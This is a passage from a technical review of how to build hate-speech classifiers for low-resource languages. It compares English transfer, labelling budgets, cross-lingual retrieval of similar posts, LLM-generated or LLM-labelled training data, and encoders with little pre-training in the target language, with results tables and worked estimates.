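| English, then 10 posts | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| English, then 2,000 posts | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

English data helped far more on HateCheck than on the usual test sets, but the type of English data mattered. With ten labelled Spanish posts, classifiers first trained on the English sentences written to fool classifiers scored 0.83, while those first trained on ordinary English tweets scored 0.59. Part of this advantage may come from similar style, because people wrote both those sentences and the HateCheck cases by hand.

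In Arabic and Hindi, additional labels almost erased what the classifiers had learned from English, even though scores on the usual tests rose. The researchers attribute the loss to narrow data. The Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and politics, and the Arabic ones from keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. These two datasets also have the lowest shares of hateful posts, 12% and 22%, so the classifiers may just have become less likely to flag any post. A lower threshold for flagging might have recovered some of the loss, but the researchers did not report a measure that would show this.

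### What a labelling budget buys

To describe how quickly the gains shrink, Röttger and colleagues fitted the formula

F = β₀ + β₁ ln N,

where F is macro-F1 and N is the number of labelled posts. Each doubling of N adds β₁ ln 2. For XLM-T in Spanish, that is 5.9 points without English and 2.5 with it. One more post adds about β₁/N, so the 1,000th post is worth a hundredth of the 10th. Even this is too optimistic for large samples. Without English, the formula predicts 0.86 at 2,000 Spanish posts, and the actual score was 0.81.

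The next table shows the average gain from each step across the five languages, and roughly how many extra posts are needed per point.

| Step | Gain without English | Posts per point | Gain with English | Posts per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 200 posts | 20.6 points | 9 | 8.8 points | 20 |
| 200 to 500 | 4.2 | 70 | 1.6 | 190 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 2.0 | 250 | 1.6 | 310 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.8 | 1,250 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

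A developer who can pay for 3,000 labels could train on 500 posts instead of 2,000. This would lower the classifier's score by just under three points but leave 2,500 posts for validation and testing. If 30% of a 2,000-post test set is hateful and the classifier catches 70% of those posts, the margin of error on its recall is about plus or minus four points. With a 500-post test set, it would be about seven.

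Röttger and colleagues used 500 labelled validation posts (300 in Arabic) to choose the best of the five training passes, so their "ten-post" classifiers depended on several hundred labels. They acknowledge that these validation sets also cost money.

The labelling budget also assumes that the posts come from a collection in which hate is common. The Italian dataset was gathered this way, and an average sample of 200 posts from it contained about 84 hateful ones. At the average rate in the one-day Twitter sample, a developer would have to label about 29,000 random posts to find as many. After the first few hundred labels, collecting posts in a new way is probably better than labelling more of the same kind, as Röttger and colleagues also recommend.

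### Borrowing similar posts from other languages

A developer can supplement the labelled posts in a new language with only the most similar posts from other languages, instead of a whole English dataset. *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) tested this in eight languages, including the five above.

1. An embedding model turns each of about 266,000 labelled posts from 14 datasets into a list of 1,024 numbers. Two thirds of the posts are in English.
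2. The same model converts the developer's few labelled posts, and a search program finds their nearest neighbours in the pool, leaving out posts in the developer's language.
3. The developer fine-tunes XLM-T on both sets together, keeping the labels that the borrowed posts already had.

The table averages macro-F1 over the eight languages.

| Labelled posts | These posts only | With 2,000 borrowed posts | After 20,000 English posts |
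|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Retrieval therefore matched the English stage with a tenth as many borrowed posts. The comparison slightly favours the English stage, because the researchers report the best of three English datasets. Retrieval saves computing time and the trouble of choosing a dataset, but it hardly reduces the number of labels a developer needs. Borrowing more than about 2,000 posts tended to lower scores, and borrowing only English posts worked about as well as borrowing from every language.

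Some of the borrowed posts mislead the classifier. In one of the researchers' examples, the retrieval system matched a hateful Spanish tweet telling someone to shut up with an almost identical English one. The researchers count this as a good match, but the English tweet is labelled "not hateful", so the classifier trains on two versions of the same insult with opposite labels. In another example, the system matched a harmless Spanish post about Arab sheikhs with a French insult against Arabs. Removing near-duplicates helped in three languages, but it would not fix conflicting labels.

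Retrieval also depends on an embedding model that works well in the developer's language. All eight languages have plenty of text online, so the results provide little evidence about Tigrinya or Twi.

### Training posts that an LLM writes or labels

LLMs can write training examples in many languages, and the results for general classification are encouraging. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) covers 11 languages, and in some settings its classifiers trained on generated text came within 5% of those trained on real data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) used Llama-3-70B to write examples for sentiment, topic and intent classification in 11 languages, including Telugu and Welsh. The method still needed some human-written starting examples, and the generated text was not very varied.

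Lack of variety is a bigger problem for abuse, where a classifier has to recognise many different insults. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic text politely, and those trained on LLM-written toxic text did worse than those trained on human data. The LLMs kept repeating a few insults. Qwen3-32B used one swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common term in the human data. *PersonaHate* (2026) tries to increase variety by having an LLM write as many different personas, but it covers only English and is not presented as a replacement for human data. In Korean, Shin and colleagues improved offensive language detection with GPT-written examples, according to Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*.

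Having an LLM label real posts avoids the problem of variety but adds errors. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 7,838 texts. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Because hateful posts are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 5% of posts are hateful and an LLM catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about two thirds of the "hateful" training examples will be wrong.

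There is little evidence from low-resource languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o and bilingual annotators agreed on safety labels in South Asian languages at a kappa of about 0.63, but they were labelling LLM outputs, not social media posts. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 LLMs on hate speech and had 55 people label 100 posts to estimate how much humans agree with one another. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell an LLM's errors from ordinary disagreement.

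### Languages the encoder barely saw

The label curves above all come from languages with plenty of text in XLM-R's pre-training data. For languages with little or none, the clearest evidence comes from topic classification. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,004 sentences that professional translators translated into more than 200 languages, with the same 701 used for training in each language. Every language therefore had the same labels, while the amount of pre-training text varied. The table gives accuracy for four language families.

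| Languages | Word-counting classifier | XLM-R, labels in the language | XLM-R, English labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dravidian (such as Tamil) | 65% | 88% | 88% |
| Atlantic-Congo (such as Yorùbá) | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Nilotic (such as Nuer) | 59% | 54% | 35% |
| Mande (such as Bambara) | 57% | 49% | 33% |

XLM-R's pre-training included all four of the Dravidian languages but few or none from the other three families. In the Dravidian languages, adding labelled posts in the target language to English ones did not improve XLM-R's score. In the other families it raised the score by 16 to 19 points, but XLM-R still did worse than a simple classifier with no pre-training. Labelled posts therefore matter most where pre-training text is missing, but 701 of them were far from enough to replace it.

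Additional pre-training text helped much more. Across 56 African languages, the average score was 59% for XLM-R, 68% for AfroXLMR and 74% for a version whose pre-training covered more languages. All three used the same labelled sentences. Adelani and colleagues had added machine translations for languages with less than 10 MB of text. Languages did not need a lot of text, since nearly every language with 0.1 GB in XLM-R's pre-training reached 80%, and gains levelled off above 1 GB.

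Abuse may be easier to learn from labels than topics are, because a few distinctive words often identify it. The best test is Gaim and colleagues' Tigrinya dataset, which has 12,317 labelled YouTube comments for training and 900 for testing, half of them abusive. Nearly a third of the dataset is in Latin letters or mixed script.

| Encoder | Pre-training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TiRoBERTa | Tigrinya only | 0.87 |
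| AfroXLMR-76L | 76 African languages | 0.85 |
| AfriBERTa | 11 African languages | 0.83 |
| XLM-R (base) | 100 languages, not Tigrinya | 0.81 |

XLM-R did quite well for an encoder with no Tigrinya in its pre-training, though its pre-training did include the related Amharic. But even with more than 12,000 labelled comments, it scored 5.6 points below TiRoBERTa, which has less than half as many parameters. That gap is 50 of the 900 test comments. On sentiment the gap was much wider, at 23 points. If XLM-R gained 2.5 points each time the labels doubled, as XLM-T did in Spanish after the English stage, it would need about 57,000 labelled comments to close the 5.6-point gap. It would probably need more, because gains fell off faster than this formula predicts. The encoders also differ in vocabulary and design, so not all of the gap is due to Tigrinya text in pre-training.

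Unlabelled text doesn't reliably make up for a lack of labelled posts either. Belay and colleagues tried a low-effort form of extra pre-training for the AfriHate languages, using tweets from a sentiment dataset with the labels removed. It raised average macro-F1 by less than a point. Their large gain in Yorùbá disappeared when they added another round of pre-training on posts from an emotion dataset, which cut the score from 78 to 55, so the gain may have been partly luck.

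A developer may not have to choose between labelled posts and unlabelled text, because collecting posts to label also produces unlabelled text. Gaim and colleagues gathered 4.1 million comments and labelled fewer than 14,000. They trained simple word representations on the full collection, which helped them expand a short list of search terms to 8,728 words. Of the comments they found with these words, 65% were abusive, compared with 14% of a random sample. A developer could also use the full collection to continue an encoder's pre-training, as Tonneau and colleagues did with Nigerian tweets.
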